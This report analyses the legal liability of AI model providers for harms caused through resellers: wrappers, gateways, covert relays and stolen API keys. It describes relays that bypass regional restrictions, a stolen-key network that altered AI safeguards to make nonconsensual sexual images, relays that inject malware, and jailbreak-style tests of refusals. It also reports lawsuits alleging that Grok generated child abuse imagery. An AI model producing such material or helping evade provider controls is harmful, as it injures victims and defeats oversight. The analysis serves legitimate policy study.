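# Liability of AI model providers for harms that reach people through unknown resellers

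## How an AI model reaches people its provider has never met

A model provider is a company that runs a large AI model and sells access to it. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Some of their customers use the model directly, through a chat service such as ChatGPT. Many others are businesses that build the model into their own products or resell access to it, and these businesses have their own customers. A harmful request can therefore come from a person the provider does not know, through a company it may never have examined. Several areas of existing law bear on who should pay for the resulting harm, but legislators and courts made most of the relevant rules for other industries.

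### One request, from end to end

This trade centres on foundation models, which *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes as models that their makers train on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. The same model can draft a letter, summarise a contract or write computer code. Providers normally keep their strongest models on computers they control and let outside software reach them through an API (application programming interface), an agreed format in which one program sends a request and another returns an answer.

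To use the API, a business opens an account with the provider, which records who the customer is, how it pays and how much it has used. The provider issues an API key, a long secret string that Microsoft describes as a customer's "unique access code". The key works much like a password with no second check. Any program that sends it gets the service, and the provider bills the key's account. According to Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, providers charge by the token, a small chunk of text, and many don't cap how many tokens an account can use before the next bill.

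Suppose a man wants a fake bank letter to cheat a retired teacher out of her savings. He describes the letter in a letter-writing app. The app's server adds instructions about tone and layout, then sends the provider the text, the name of a model and the app's API key. The provider's system checks the key, finds the app company's account, runs any safety checks that apply and passes the text to the model. The provider adds a small charge to the app company's bill and returns the draft to the app's server, which shows it to the man. His device never connects to the provider's computers, and the provider's records show the request as coming from the app company.

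The message can include information about him in one optional field. OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that a developer may attach a "safety identifier", a stable code for each end user, so that OpenAI can block that code instead of the whole app. OpenAI tells developers to make the code by scrambling an email address or an internal user number, so that they don't send personal information. At best, the provider learns that a particular, unnamed user of this app asked for the letter.

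### Four routes to the model

The letter app is a wrapper, an application sold under its own name whose features run on a provider's model. The provider has a contract with the app company, and the app company has one with the man. The man has no contract with the provider and may not even know whose model wrote his letter. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an earlier version of its standard contract with developers, let a customer build the API into its applications and offer them to end users, as does its later services agreement. In return, the *Business Terms* make the customer responsible for everything end users do through the application and require it to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party sues over it. The customer may sell its application, but it may not share its credentials or resell access to its account.

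Some wrappers also change the model. Williams and colleagues use the term "downstream developer" only for a firm that modifies someone else's foundation model, whether by fine-tuning it (training it further on chosen examples), by building software around it that extends what it can do, or in other ways. Their study excludes firms that use a model as it stands. The difference matters for liability because a firm that has weakened a model's safety features has contributed to the harm, while a firm that merely passes text along may not have.

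A gateway passes its customers' requests directly to one or more providers' models. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, require any "model-access intermediary" that lets third parties reach OpenAI's models directly to get OpenAI's review and approval beforehand. An application does not need this approval merely because its features run on those models. The distinction depends on whether customers get access to the model itself, as a gateway's customers do, or only a product made with it, such as a letter from the letter app.

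The web-hosting company Vercel runs a gateway. A developer sends Vercel a request with a Vercel key and names a model, and Vercel forwards the request to a company that serves that model. Cloud marketplaces such as Microsoft's Azure, Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex also sell other companies' models to their own account holders. A request can pass through both kinds of reseller: Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* shows that Vercel may send a request for an Anthropic model to run on Amazon's or Google's cloud. If the letter app bought its access that way, the man would have a contract with the app company, the app company with Vercel, Vercel with the cloud company and the cloud company with Anthropic. Each firm knows only the parties it deals with directly, so Anthropic would know neither the app company nor the man.

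Relays look like wrappers from outside, but they forward requests through their own accounts without the provider's permission. *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region...* (Markovic 2026), which takes its number from a count by the security firm Team Cymru, describes how relays pool many accounts and hand out their own keys, so that the provider sees only the relay. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, Dagher and Xiao 2026) describes resellers in a Beijing office building who take payment in yuan and forward requests to Claude and ChatGPT through accounts registered abroad. On paper the contracts match those of the wrapper route, but the relay operator breaks its agreement with the provider by contracting with its customer, and the provider believes it is serving an ordinary account holder.

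The relay's customers may know little more than the provider does. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 such services, which they call shadow APIs, and found that individuals without a transparent identity ran 15 of them. They also tested 24 endpoints, the addresses at which a service offers a particular model, from three of the services. About 46 per cent failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers with those typical of the advertised model. Fingerprinting gives probabilities, not proof, and the result covers only those three services. It still matters for liability, because a victim who traces a forged letter to a relay selling "GPT-5" cannot be sure that OpenAI's model wrote it.

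The last route is through stolen credentials. The provider has a contract with the key's owner, but the thief has no contract with either of them and may well sell access to others. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes the company's allegations against a group it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft, members collected customer credentials exposed in public sources, used them to enter AI services including its own Azure OpenAI Service, altered what those services would do, and resold the access with instructions for making sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Microsoft divides the network into creators, who built the tools; "providers", who adapted and supplied them and whom this report would call resellers; and users, who made the images.

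When someone uses a stolen key, the account records name the innocent firm it was stolen from, which also gets the bill. Unit 42 has handled thefts that ran up nearly a million dollars in charges before anyone noticed. Microsoft revoked the first stolen key it found and soon saw others on an anonymous message board. When it sued in December 2024, it could not name any of its ten defendants, and by February 2025 it had publicly named four people, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Relays often use stolen keys, since their operators need cheap access in order to sell it at a discount. Unit 42 has seen attackers plug a stolen key into a relay within minutes. Many relay customers are developers who want a lower price, and the company behind the letter app could be one of them, running a legitimate product on a stolen key without knowing it.

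### Two different strangers

One problem in these chains is the unvetted reseller, a business that buys from the provider and sells onward although the provider has never looked into it or does not know that it resells. The relay is the clearest example. Any remedy has to work through the provider's dealings with its direct customer, by checking who opened the account, who controls it, and whether its traffic looks like that of a single business. Theft complicates this, because the provider may have checked the account holder carefully and still be serving someone else.

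The other problem is the unknown end user. Even a perfect check on the letter-app company would not identify the man with the forged letter. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises developers that users should generally have to register and log in, and that asking for a credit card or an identity card reduces the risk further, but it does not make these checks a condition of service. For visitors who have not signed in, Vercel suggests sending a session number in place of a user code. Sometimes, therefore, the app company has a name and the provider has only a code, and a court could order the app company to match the two, but sometimes no company in the chain has a name.

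Both problems can arise in a lawful chain. OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register their applications in November 2022 and relied on monitoring instead. The approval rule for intermediaries came four years later and does not cover ordinary wrappers. A law that addresses one problem may not solve the other. An approved gateway can have thousands of customers whose own users are anonymous, and a relay operator can evade a duty to record end users' names by inventing them.

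### The legal ideas that the comparison needs

The legal terms here follow American usage. In the forged bank letter example, the man who sends the letter and takes the teacher's money is directly liable to her because he committed the wrong. Secondary liability means being held legally responsible for a wrong that someone else committed. The owner of the letter app might be secondarily liable if she knew about the fraud and kept helping him.

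A person is negligent if they owe someone reasonable care, fail to take it, and cause harm as a result. The app's owner might be negligent if she ignored a dozen complaints about forged bank letters. Strict liability does not require carelessness. If a kettle explodes because of a manufacturing flaw, its maker must pay the customer it burns, however thorough the factory's inspections were.

Under either rule, the victim must show that the defendant caused the harm in a sense the law accepts, and a third party's crime can break the chain of causation. A shop that sells a crowbar is ordinarily not liable to a householder when a burglar uses it to force the door. But courts often hold the earlier party liable when the crime was the very danger that made its conduct careless, as when a hotel leaves the lock on a guest's room broken and a thief walks in. Much of the argument about model providers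 is over whether they resemble the shop or the hotel, and the answer may differ from one route to another.

A safe harbour is a rule that shields an intermediary from liability, sometimes on conditions. American copyright law, for example, generally spares a video site from paying damages for a user's pirated upload if the site removes it promptly after the owner complains. A regulatory duty is an obligation that the state enforces. It differs from damages, which a court orders a wrongdoer to pay to the victim. For example, a regulator can fine a bank for failing to check a customer, and none of the fine may go to the people the customer defrauded.

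Damages are a weak remedy against judgment-proof defendants, who have too little money to pay or are too hard to find. The letter-writer is judgment-proof if he lives abroad under a false name and has already spent the teacher's savings. The relay operator who served him may be no easier to reach. That is largely why people look to the provider, which has a known address and the means to pay. But the ability to pay is not in itself a ground for liability.

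### The question and the terms of comparison

When someone uses a model through a reseller to harm another person, under what conditions should the model's provider be liable, and to whom? The bodies of law that might answer this can be compared on four features. The first is what triggers liability, which may be an injury or only a missing check. The second is what the provider must know, which may be the particular wrong, warning signs that a careful firm would have noticed, or nothing. The third is what the provider must do, such as identify customers, refuse some of them, remove material or report suspicions. The fourth is who can enforce the rule, which may be the victims or only a regulator.

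The contract between OpenAI and the letter-app company illustrates the comparison because it already allocates some responsibility. A breach of the terms or an outsider's claim over the app triggers the app company's responsibility. Under the Business Terms, the company is responsible for all activity under its account, whether or not it knows about it. It must follow OpenAI's policies, ensure that its users do too, and not share its API keys. Only OpenAI can enforce these terms against the app company, and the retired teacher who lost the money is not a party to the contract.

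## What a provider can see and stop when a reseller stands in between

The contract between OpenAI and the letter-app company makes the company responsible for what its users do. Anyone who wants to hold OpenAI liable despite that contract will ask what OpenAI could have noticed and what it could have done about it. On most routes, a provider sees nearly all of the harmful act but learns almost nothing about who is committing it.

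### What reaches the provider

A model can only answer text that it receives. When the man asks for his fake bank letter, OpenAI's system processes the bank's name, the sum he wants, whatever he types about the teacher and the app's own instructions on layout, then produces the whole letter. The same is true when a request comes through a relay or on a stolen key. Some cloud marketplaces are an exception because they run the model on their own computers, so the cloud company handles the text and the model's maker may receive none of it.

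The provider can't tell the man's purpose from the text of his request, because a bank that trains its staff to spot forgeries could send an almost identical one. The two would be distinguished by context, such as how the customer signed up, who pays and whether anyone has complained, but most of that stays with the app company.

Besides the text, the provider has the name and payment details the account holder gave, the account's usage history, and the network address each request comes from. On the wrapper route, that address belongs to the app's server, so it is the same for all the app's users.

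| Route | Account the provider sees | What separates one end user from another | Who might know the end user's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper | The app company's | A scrambled code, if the app sends one | The app company, if it makes users register |
| Approved gateway or cloud marketplace | The gateway's or the cloud company's | A code, if every firm in the chain passes it on | An app company further down, or nobody |
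| Relay | One of many that the relay controls | Usually nothing | The relay operator, perhaps |
| Stolen credentials | The victim's | Usually nothing | Perhaps nobody |

The scrambled code is OpenAI's optional safety identifier. A closer link is technically possible. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) describe a feature called Sign in with ChatGPT, which developers can use to let people connect their own ChatGPT accounts to an app. If the letter app worked that way, OpenAI would have an account for the man as well as one for the app company. The terms don't require developers to offer the feature, and many honest users would rather not tell OpenAI which other apps they use. Still, the feature weakens any claim that providers are technically unable to identify end users.

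### What the provider can do about it

OpenAI divides its safeguards into two layers, according to *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (虎嗅网, 2026), a commentary about OpenAI's new rule for intermediaries, published on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The first layer is inside the model, which OpenAI trains to refuse certain requests. This protection applies however a request reaches the model, because a reseller forwards requests and cannot retrain the model. The second layer depends on systems and people around the model, and it weakens when the provider knows less about who is asking.

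Filters, which score each prompt or answer and block the worst, belong to the outer layer but work without identifying the user. They suit material that is harmful whoever asks for it, most clearly child sexual abuse material. OpenAI also reports that material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. A letter in a bank's name is harder to filter, because a filter strict enough to stop a forger would also stop the bank's training department.

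Pattern detection handles that problem better because it compares requests over time. One letter in a bank's name could be legitimate, but three hundred letters in the names of forty banks, all asking pensioners to move their savings, clearly indicate fraud. To see this pattern, the provider needs a way to link the letters. Suppose the letter app sends OpenAI 60,000 requests a month. Without safety identifiers, the forger's letters are half a per cent of the requests from an account that still looks like a letter app. With identifiers, all three hundred carry the same code. If the forger uses a relay that spreads its traffic over a hundred accounts, each account may show only three of the letters.

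Providers do catch organised misuse in this way. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reports that state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. In response, the company combined its scattered rules on deception into a single section, which also covers building tools for such campaigns. These are only the cases Anthropic found, and they don't show how many it missed.

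Some business customers negotiate zero-retention contracts, under which the provider does not store prompts or answers after responding. Law firms and hospitals have good reasons to want this. Filters can still run while the provider processes a request, but an investigator who receives the teacher's complaint six weeks later has no text to read. The provider may have kept a count of flagged requests, but not the letter. If a gateway holds such a contract, the provider has no stored text for any of the gateway's customers, including those who never asked for zero retention.

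A provider can also check who its customers are. In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users for proof of identity. Determined people often get past such checks.

The provider can still suspend access on every route, but suspension is often too blunt. 虎嗅网 points out that when many users share one key, OpenAI sees a single caller and can act only against the whole key. Unless the app sends safety identifiers, OpenAI can't stop one forger without cutting off everyone else who writes letters with the app. The provider thus needs information from its customers to stop harm without hurting bystanders, but it mostly lets them decide whether to send it.

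### OpenAI's changing rules, 2021 to 2026

OpenAI has tried three ways of dealing with the businesses between it and its end users. The changelog in its usage policies dates each change. In February 2021 the company clarified that it did not permit apps that generate tweets or Instagram posts, and in March it added detailed requirements to apply case by case. By November 2021 it was sorting uses into those it almost always approved and those it disallowed. In January 2022 it simplified its guidelines for copywriting and article writing, the category closest to the letter app, and in March it reorganised the policies around a process called App Review.

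On 25 October 2022, OpenAI told developers that they no longer had to wait for approval after submitting an app, provided they followed its policies. It called this an "outcomes-based approach". On 9 November, three weeks before ChatGPT came out, it replaced registration with automated and manual monitoring.

The third approach brings back approval, but only for some intermediaries. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists the announcement, "Broad access through consistent standards", under 21 October 2026. The rule for model-access intermediaries took effect on 20 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives model routers and AI gateways as examples of the services covered. An approved partner must match OpenAI's safeguards, investigate suspected misuse and align its enforcement with that of other services. 虎嗅网 takes the last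 condition to mean that a user banned from one gateway should not be able to carry on at another.

The letter app is an ordinary wrapper, so it needs no approval and remains under the November 2022 rules, though the rest of the policies still apply to it. Wrappers may be hard to distinguish from gateways. An app with one text box that passes whatever the user types to GPT and shows whatever comes back is formally an application, but it gives users something close to direct access. The policy says that the approval rule does not apply "solely because" an application integrates the models, and it contains no further test.

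This history is weak evidence about whether asking questions beforehand prevents harm. While the rules changed, the models grew far more capable and the number of users grew too, and the changelog contains no figures on misuse under any of the three approaches. The newest rule had been in force for about two weeks at the start of December 2026.

A company that reviewed individual apps in 2021 cannot easily argue that such review is impossible. It can argue that at its present size review would cost too much, or that it would find too little. The second argument is a good one, because a reviewer could have learned that the letter app writes letters, but not that one customer would use it to forge them. Review suits a gateway better, because a reviewer can check at the time whether the gateway keeps records of its users and whether anyone there reads complaints.

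### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic's main rule about who may buy is based on where the customer comes from and who owns it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) sets out the version in force since 12 November 2026. The policy bars the use of Claude in regions that Anthropic does not support, and bars any entity that is incorporated or headquartered in such a region, or is majority-owned or controlled by people or organisations from there. Anthropic introduced its ownership test in September 2025 and called the 2026 text a clarification.

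If a parent company in an unsupported region owns 60 per cent of a software firm in Singapore, the firm is not allowed to use Claude, wherever its staff work. If the parent owned 40 per cent, the firm could use Claude unless the parent controlled it by other means, such as the right to appoint its directors. Anthropic must therefore learn who owns and controls a customer, which share registers do not always show and which the customer has a strong reason to hide.

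The rule doesn't help in the case of the man and his bank letter, since the letter-app company might be entirely American. It does affect the unvetted reseller, but with mixed results. Zhang and colleagues name regional restrictions, high prices and payment barriers as the reasons people turn to relays. A company that would have bought openly may then buy from a relay, and the provider no longer knows who its customer is. The rule can still deter some excluded buyers, because relays are worse and less reliable than the real service, which gives a serious business good reason not to build on one.

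### What the relay market is like

Prices alone can help distinguish legitimate resellers from others. 虎嗅网 puts access from pooled accounts at 5 to 30 per cent of the official price. Legitimate resellers cannot match this, because one that paid list price would lose at least $700 on every $1,000 of use. OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 300 models, sells at the model makers' own prices and takes 5.5 per cent when customers add money to their accounts. EasyRouter, a newer service launched by the head of the Chinese company Cheetah Mobile, offers 15 per cent off, which its founder attributes to channel discounts from cloud companies. Channel discounts could explain a 15 per cent reduction, but at 90 per cent off either somebody else is paying or the buyer is not getting the advertised model.

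Zhang and colleagues, mostly at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, searched for relays in the code published with AI research papers. They counted a service as a relay only if it sold access on its own credentials and did not disclose where it sent requests, which excluded Azure and OpenRouter. They started with 2,113 papers with published code from two leading AI conferences of 2024. In 92 of these projects the code called a language model through an API, and 21 of the 92 used at least one relay. The researchers then searched GitHub for the relays' addresses, which led them to more projects and more relays, and repeated the search until they found nothing new. They ended with 17 relays and 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review.

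This sampling method finds the relays that researchers use. It provides little information about relays that cater to fraudsters, and the share of relay traffic that harms anyone remains unknown. It does show that many relay customers are ordinary people doing ordinary work. The trade is also unstable and largely anonymous. Only one of the 17 services had a valid company registration, and four had closed by the time the paper appeared.

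The researchers chose three services for close testing and compared eight models on each with the official versions, averaging three runs. On mathematics and science questions, one service fell short of the official models by an average of only 2.64 percentage points. The largest gap was on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82 per cent correctly through the official API and about 37 per cent through the relays. On a test of legal reasoning, the same model scored 40 to 43 points lower through the relays.

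The fingerprint test does not support substitution, the seemingly obvious explanation. At all three services, the answers sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash matched that model, though only loosely at one of them. The three services also agreed with the official model on almost the same share of the medical questions, between 49.57 and 49.65 per cent, which would fit a common supplier or a common fault. Performance data cannot settle the cause, according to the paper. 虎嗅网 blames throttling and heavy processing by the relays, which is plausible but unproven.

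Substitution did turn up elsewhere, among the 11 of 24 endpoints that failed the test. In seven of the 11, the closest match was a different model from the same company, and in four of those seven it was newer or larger than the one ordered. For the remaining four endpoints, the closest match was another company's model. Two of the three services selling "GPT-5" gave answers that resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model from the Chinese company Zhipu. To check the test's accuracy, the researchers set up six endpoints of their own, three honest and three not. The test was right 96 per cent of the time and wrongly flagged an honest endpoint 3 per cent of the time. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so chance does not explain the 11 failures.

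Even if the advertised model wrote the teacher's letter, a relay may have changed the output. A separate study, *Your Agent Is Mine*, examined 28 paid relays and 400 free ones. According to 虎嗅网, nine of them inserted malicious code into answers, and 17 tried to take cloud passwords that the researchers had planted as bait.

The audit also found mixed evidence on whether relays weaken a model's refusals. The researchers sent harmful requests, disguised in several known ways, and scored the answers from 0 (harmless) to 1. Under one disguise, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through the official API and about 0.67 through the relays, so the official service gave the more harmful answers. Under another, GPT-5 mini scored 0.04 through one relay and 0.02 through the official API, both very low. Nothing here suggests that these three relays were selling models stripped of their safeguards, as the Storm-2139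 group allegedly did.

Scale makes relays hard for a provider to shut down. Anthropic has described one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. If Anthropic suspended 100 of them a day, it would need at least 200 days to suspend them all, even if the operator opened no new ones. Eleven of the 17 services in the audit run on the same open-source program or its offshoot. The software manages keys, distributes requests among them, and automatically retries failed requests, so the relay's customers may notice only a short delay when it loses an account.

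### Could not know, did not ask, chose not to know

American law treats a provider's ignorance differently depending on its cause. Courts rarely fault a defendant for not knowing what no reasonable effort would have revealed. Failing to ask counts against a defendant only if the law imposes a duty to ask or if there were warning signs that a careful firm would have followed up. Courts may treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that this "willful blindness" requires a defendant to believe that a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

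On the wrapper route, OpenAI could not have learned the forger's name from his request. It could have learned more about the app, but it did not ask after November 2022. This is unlikely to be wilful blindness, because the company had replaced registration with monitoring and had no particular reason to suspect this app. Its position changes if the monitoring works. Once OpenAI's filters have flagged forty forged bank letters under one safety identifier, lawyers would say the company is on notice about that user, and it can block the identifier without knowing his name.

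A provider that approves a gateway knows who runs it and what the operator promised to do about misuse. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun launched one such service, b.ai, in May 2026, with blockchain logins and anonymous payment. It had more than two million users by July. 虎嗅网 expects that b.ai will have to change radically or give up GPT, since a gateway that promises anonymity can hardly promise investigations. If OpenAI approved such a gateway unchanged, it would be hard to describe its ignorance of the users as anything but a choice. But a competitor that never reviews its gateways knows less, so a liability rule based on actual knowledge would expose the more careful company to more lawsuits.

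Relay operators deceive the provider, which often cannot know when an account opens that it will serve a relay. That defence weakens with time. Zhang and colleagues reported their findings to the official providers and received partial acknowledgement, so some providers have heard about particular relays. Knowing that a relay exists does not identify the accounts behind it, but a provider could find them by buying access like any other customer, sending an unusual sentence through the relay, and searching its own logs for the account that submitted it. The test would fail if the relay had substituted another model, or if a zero-retention contract left no logs. Where the test would work, a provider that knew of a large relay and never tried it would need to explain why.

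Customer checks don't catch stolen credentials, because the customer whom the provider checked is genuine. The provider therefore could not know about the theft at the start, but it measures every request as it arrives. If an account normally spends $400 a month on short letters and then spends $30,000 in a weekend, from new addresses and on a different model, someone else is almost certainly using it. The account's owner may not look at the bill until the end of the month, but the provider can choose to have its staff alerted sooner.

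## Who pays under ordinary American tort and product law

A provider that could have spotted a thief or a forger is not automatically liable to their victims. Tort law, the rules under which injured people sue for compensation, also limits who may sue and for what kinds of loss. American courts have barely begun to apply it to cases where a wrongdoer reaches a model through someone else's software. One pending case raises this problem directly, although the plaintiffs have since changed an important part of their account.

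### The Tennessee suit against xAI

In December 2025, an anonymous Instagram user warned a young woman in Tennessee that someone she knew was sharing sexual pictures of her. They were AI fakes based on real photographs, apparently including her yearbook portrait. The user also sent a link to a Discord chat server that held fakes of at least 18 other girls, many of them from her school. Local police arrested the perpetrator later that month.

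The young woman and two other victims, both still minors, sued xAI, the maker of the Grok model, in a California federal court on 16 March 2026. The claims in their lawyers' filing, Martin, Chalos and colleagues' *Class Action Complaint* (2026), are allegations. The plaintiffs say the police told one victim's mother that the perpetrator had used xAI's technology through an app on his phone, which the plaintiffs do not name. Huo (2026), in *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, reported for NPR that he had not used the Grok chatbot or X, the social network that xAI also owns.

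They allege that its operator had a licence from xAI or had bought access another way, and that xAI used the app as "a cut-out or middleman" to profit from illegal uses while avoiding liability. They allege this "on information and belief", the phrase American lawyers use for something they suspect but cannot yet prove. In effect, they accuse xAI of choosing the wrapper route to distance itself from users.

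xAI does not offer its image model for download, so an app can produce a Grok image only by sending a request to computers that xAI runs. If the app used Grok, the plaintiffs can argue that xAI itself produced the images, held them and sent them out.

The evidence that the app did use Grok is thinner. Besides what the police said, the plaintiffs cite the Grok Imagine API, which xAI announced on 28 January 2026 with HeyGen, Fal, ComfyUI, Invideo and Flora among its customers. They do not claim any of those companies made the app. The perpetrator was arrested about a month before the announcement, so the launch does not explain how he reached Grok. xAI may have sold similar access earlier, but the plaintiffs identify no such product.

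The complaint has thirteen counts, each a separate legal ground for recovery. They differ a good deal in what xAI must have known.

| Claims in the March complaint | What xAI must have known | What a middleman app changes |
|---|---|---|
| Producing, distributing and possessing child sexual abuse images (three federal counts) | That it was dealing in such images | Little, if xAI's servers made the images |
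| Benefiting from a sex-trafficking venture (federal) | That it was profiting from trafficking, or facts that should have told it so | xAI's money comes from the app, one step away from the traffickers |
| Strict liability for a defective design | Nothing | The app may count as the product and the model only as a part |
| Negligent design, negligent undertaking, negligent infliction of emotional distress | Risks that a careful company would have foreseen | xAI can say that the app's operator was better placed to prevent the harm |
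| Negligence through failing to report abuse images, as federal law requires | Facts showing an apparent offence | xAI may hold the image without the user's name |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | That severe distress was the aim, or very likely | xAI had no dealings with the perpetrator |
| Public nuisance, unfair competition, use of a person's likeness for gain | Varies with the claim | xAI may never have advertised the app |

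The first three counts rest on Masha's Law, a federal statute that lets victims of certain child-exploitation crimes choose to sue for either their actual losses or a fixed $150,000. The plaintiffs describe the fixed sum as payable per victim, then ask for it per violation. Three victims could recover $450,000 on the first basis, or $1.35 million on the second if each suffered three violations. The plaintiffs also want to represent a class of "at least thousands" of others, and a single payment to each of a thousand people would total $150 million.

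### The July amendment

On 7 July 2026 the plaintiffs amended their complaint to add a second defendant, Stability AI, which makes the Stable Diffusion image models. In March they had alleged that the app relied on Grok's image tools. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026), also an NPR report, quotes the new allegation that the app "relied on Stability AI's image-producing tools". Neither NPR nor the plaintiffs' lawyers make clear whether the three Tennessee plaintiffs still blame Grok.

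The change matters because in March the lawyers had defined their class as people whose childhood photographs "xAI/Grok" had altered. If the app never used Grok, the three plaintiffs did not belong to the class they hoped to represent. The new version has a separate class for each company. Lieff Cabraser, one of the two law firms that brought the case, says the second class covers people harmed through apps built on Stability AI's models.

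Stable Diffusion is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computer. An app built on it doesn't send requests to Stability AI, need an API key or appear in any log, so none of the four routes applies. Stability AI's control over the app ended when it released the model. The mix-up, if it was one, also shows how hard it can be to trace an image to a model, even after the police have the perpetrator's phone.

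Two more plaintiffs joined in July, and both say that men they or their classmates knew used Grok's own app. One is a Wyoming woman whose stepfather allegedly made about 7,000 images from a single childhood photograph. According to the lawsuit, xAI sent the national clearing house one report about her, without the fake images or the stepfather's network address, and did not answer investigators' repeated requests for more. Lieff Cabraser says that the clearing house found 90 per cent of xAI's reports too incomplete for the police to act on. The clearing house has made a similar complaint about many internet companies, and noted in March that the law did not require them to include more.

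xAI, which renamed itself SpaceXAI in July, did not respond to NPR's questions. AI Law Wiki's *Doe v XAI Grok CSAM Class Action 2026* listed no reply from the company in court as of April, and coverage of the July amendment mentions no ruling. The case has so far produced no reported decision on whether any of its claims is sound in law.

Courts have ruled in other suits over Grok that are easy to confuse with this one. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* describes a proposed class action by four people over images that users made with Grok itself. A California federal judge refused to pause what appears to be the same suit or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Earlier, on 30 July, a judge had let the plaintiffs keep their names secret, as Kim (2026) reported in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake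 Suit, Judge Says*. These procedural rulings do not decide liability. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* covers another proposed class action, in which the plaintiff alleges that xAI reuses Grok's abusive output as training material. Two state attorneys general have also sued several of Musk's companies over Grok's sexual images, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026).

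### Care owed to strangers

People generally owe care to anyone their conduct puts at foreseeable risk of injury, as a driver does to pedestrians she has never met. But they usually have no duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), a case about athletes whose coach had sexually abused them, the California Supreme Court held that a defendant who did not help create the danger owes protection only if it has a special relationship with the victim or the wrongdoer. Courts can narrow that duty for policy reasons, but they cannot create a duty on that basis.

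Much therefore depends on how a court describes what the provider did. The Tennessee plaintiffs stress that a user supplies only a photograph and a prompt, and that the model performs every later step. On that view, xAI's computers made the images and the company is like the driver. xAI could answer that a photocopier also performs every step after someone presses the button, and nobody sues its maker over forged banknotes. But a provider that runs its own model, unlike the photocopier's maker, receives each request before the image comes out and can refuse it. That makes the plaintiffs' comparison the better one, at least on routes where the request reaches the provider's computers, though it is much weaker against Stability AI.

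American courts also rarely allow negligence claims by strangers who have lost only money. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost income when a gas leak forced residents out of the neighbourhood, because the businesses had suffered no injury or property damage. Product liability has much the same limit. The retired teacher who lost her savings to the man with the forged bank letter would therefore probably lose a negligence or product claim against OpenAI, however careless the company had been. She would need a fraud-based claim, such as aiding and abetting, which would ordinarily require proof that OpenAI knew of the fraud.

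The teenagers are better placed. Courts are wary of claims for distress without bodily injury, but they make exceptions for people directly harmed by the defendant's conduct, and these plaintiffs report lasting insomnia, anxiety and trouble eating. They also have federal claims that do not depend on negligence.

### The criminal in between

Whether the perpetrator's crime excuses xAI depends on whether the company resembles the hotel with the broken lock. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American case law that judges often follow, extends the hotel's liability to any defendant whose conduct was careless because such a crime was likely.

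The dates in the Tennessee case are awkward for the plaintiffs on this point, because much of their most striking evidence is about what happened after the arrest. The perpetrator made his images between late July and December 2025. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the eleven days from 29 December, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The craze for asking Grok to put women in bikinis took off on 31 December, and the user's warning to an xAI engineer about children's photographs came on 1 January.

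Other evidence dates from before or during that period. Musk promoted sexual videos from the Grok Imagine tool in August, and xAI launched a "spicy mode" in October. In early November it published instructions telling the model that the word "teenage" did not necessarily mean someone was underage. A jury could find that a company doing these things should have expected abuse images. But the March complaint contains less evidence of what xAI knew in the autumn of 2025 than its length suggests.

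Negligent entrustment is narrower and covers someone who hands a dangerous object to a person she has reason to think will misuse it, such as a car to a drunk. The Restatement's version also covers supplying the object through a third person, which would suit a reseller chain, and plaintiffs have tried the doctrine against gun sellers. The Tennessee plaintiffs did not plead it, probably because they have no evidence that xAI knew anything about this user or this app. Courts would also have to extend the doctrine from objects to online services.

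Negligent entrustment could help a victim once the provider has a warning about a particular user. If OpenAI kept serving the forger's safety identifier after its filters had flagged his letters, it would be in a similar position to someone who lends a car to the same driver again after a crash. The same reasoning could apply to an account that a provider knows to be a relay. It does not help a victim harmed by the first few requests, before the provider had anything to notice.

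The Tennessee plaintiffs plead negligent undertaking. This doctrine requires a company that takes on a safety task to protect others to perform it with reasonable care, even if it had no duty to take on the task. OpenAI now reviews model-access intermediaries before approving them, so a victim could argue that it reviewed a particular gateway carelessly. Oddly, the victim would not have this argument against a competitor that reviews no intermediaries. Courts limit the problem by requiring the victim to show that the careless review increased the danger or that somebody relied on it. A victim who has never heard of the gateway will struggle to show reliance.

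### When the model is only a part

Strict product liability does not depend on what the provider knew, and in California bystanders can sue as well as buyers. The Tennessee plaintiffs list safeguards that they say other image companies use, such as removing sexual material from the training data, rejecting certain prompts and scanning each picture before the user sees it. They list these because a design defect claim often depends on showing that a safer design was available.

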